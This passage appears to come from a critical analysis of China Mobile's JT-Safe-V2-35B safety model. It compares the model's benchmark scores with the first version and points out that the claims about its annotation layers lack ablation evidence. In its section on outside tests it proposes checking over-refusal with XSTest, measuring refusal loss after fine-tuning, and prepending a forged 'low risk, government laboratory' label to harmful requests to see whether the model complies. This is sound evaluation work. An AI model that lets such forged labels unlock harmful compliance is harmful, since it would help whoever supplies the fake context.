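JT-Safe-V2 with labels scored 50.46 on Chinese-SimpleQA, lower than the first JT-Safe both with DWC (69.80) and without it (59.30). A harder test setup is unlikely to be the reason, because the scores of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B changed by less than two points between the two reports. The ablation may have used a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which case that later stage improves factual accuracy far more than the labels do. Otherwise, the second version is less accurate than the first on facts of this kind.

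Feng and colleagues call the three layers of annotation "both effective and necessary". They credit the factual layer with better grounding, the logical layer with recognising unsafe intent and the cognitive layer with steady values. These are reasonable hypotheses, but the authors never removed one layer while keeping the others, so they have no evidence that any particular layer is necessary.

### What outsiders could test

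No independent test of JT-Safe-V2-35B appears to be public. The closest is *JT-35B-Flash*, an entry by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for another China Mobile model, but it shows no scores. That model came out in May 2026, and its weights are private.

Because China Mobile released the weights of JT-Safe-V2-35B, anyone with a few suitable chips could run some of the missing tests. They could run XSTest with and without the default prefix and score the harmless and harmful questions separately. They could fine-tune the model on GSM8K or Alpaca and count how many requests it still refuses, as Cao and colleagues did with eight other models. They could also put a forged label such as "low risk, government laboratory" in front of a harmful request to see whether it makes the model more likely to comply.

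Outsiders can't compare China Mobile's model with a matching one trained without labels, which is the most important test, because China Mobile released only the post-trained model and not the base model or the labelled documents. An independent group could label public web text, which often comes with addresses and dates, and train small models on it with real labels, shuffled labels and no labels. Giving all of them the same safety training would then show whether the labels affect refusals, which neither of China Mobile's reports has established.
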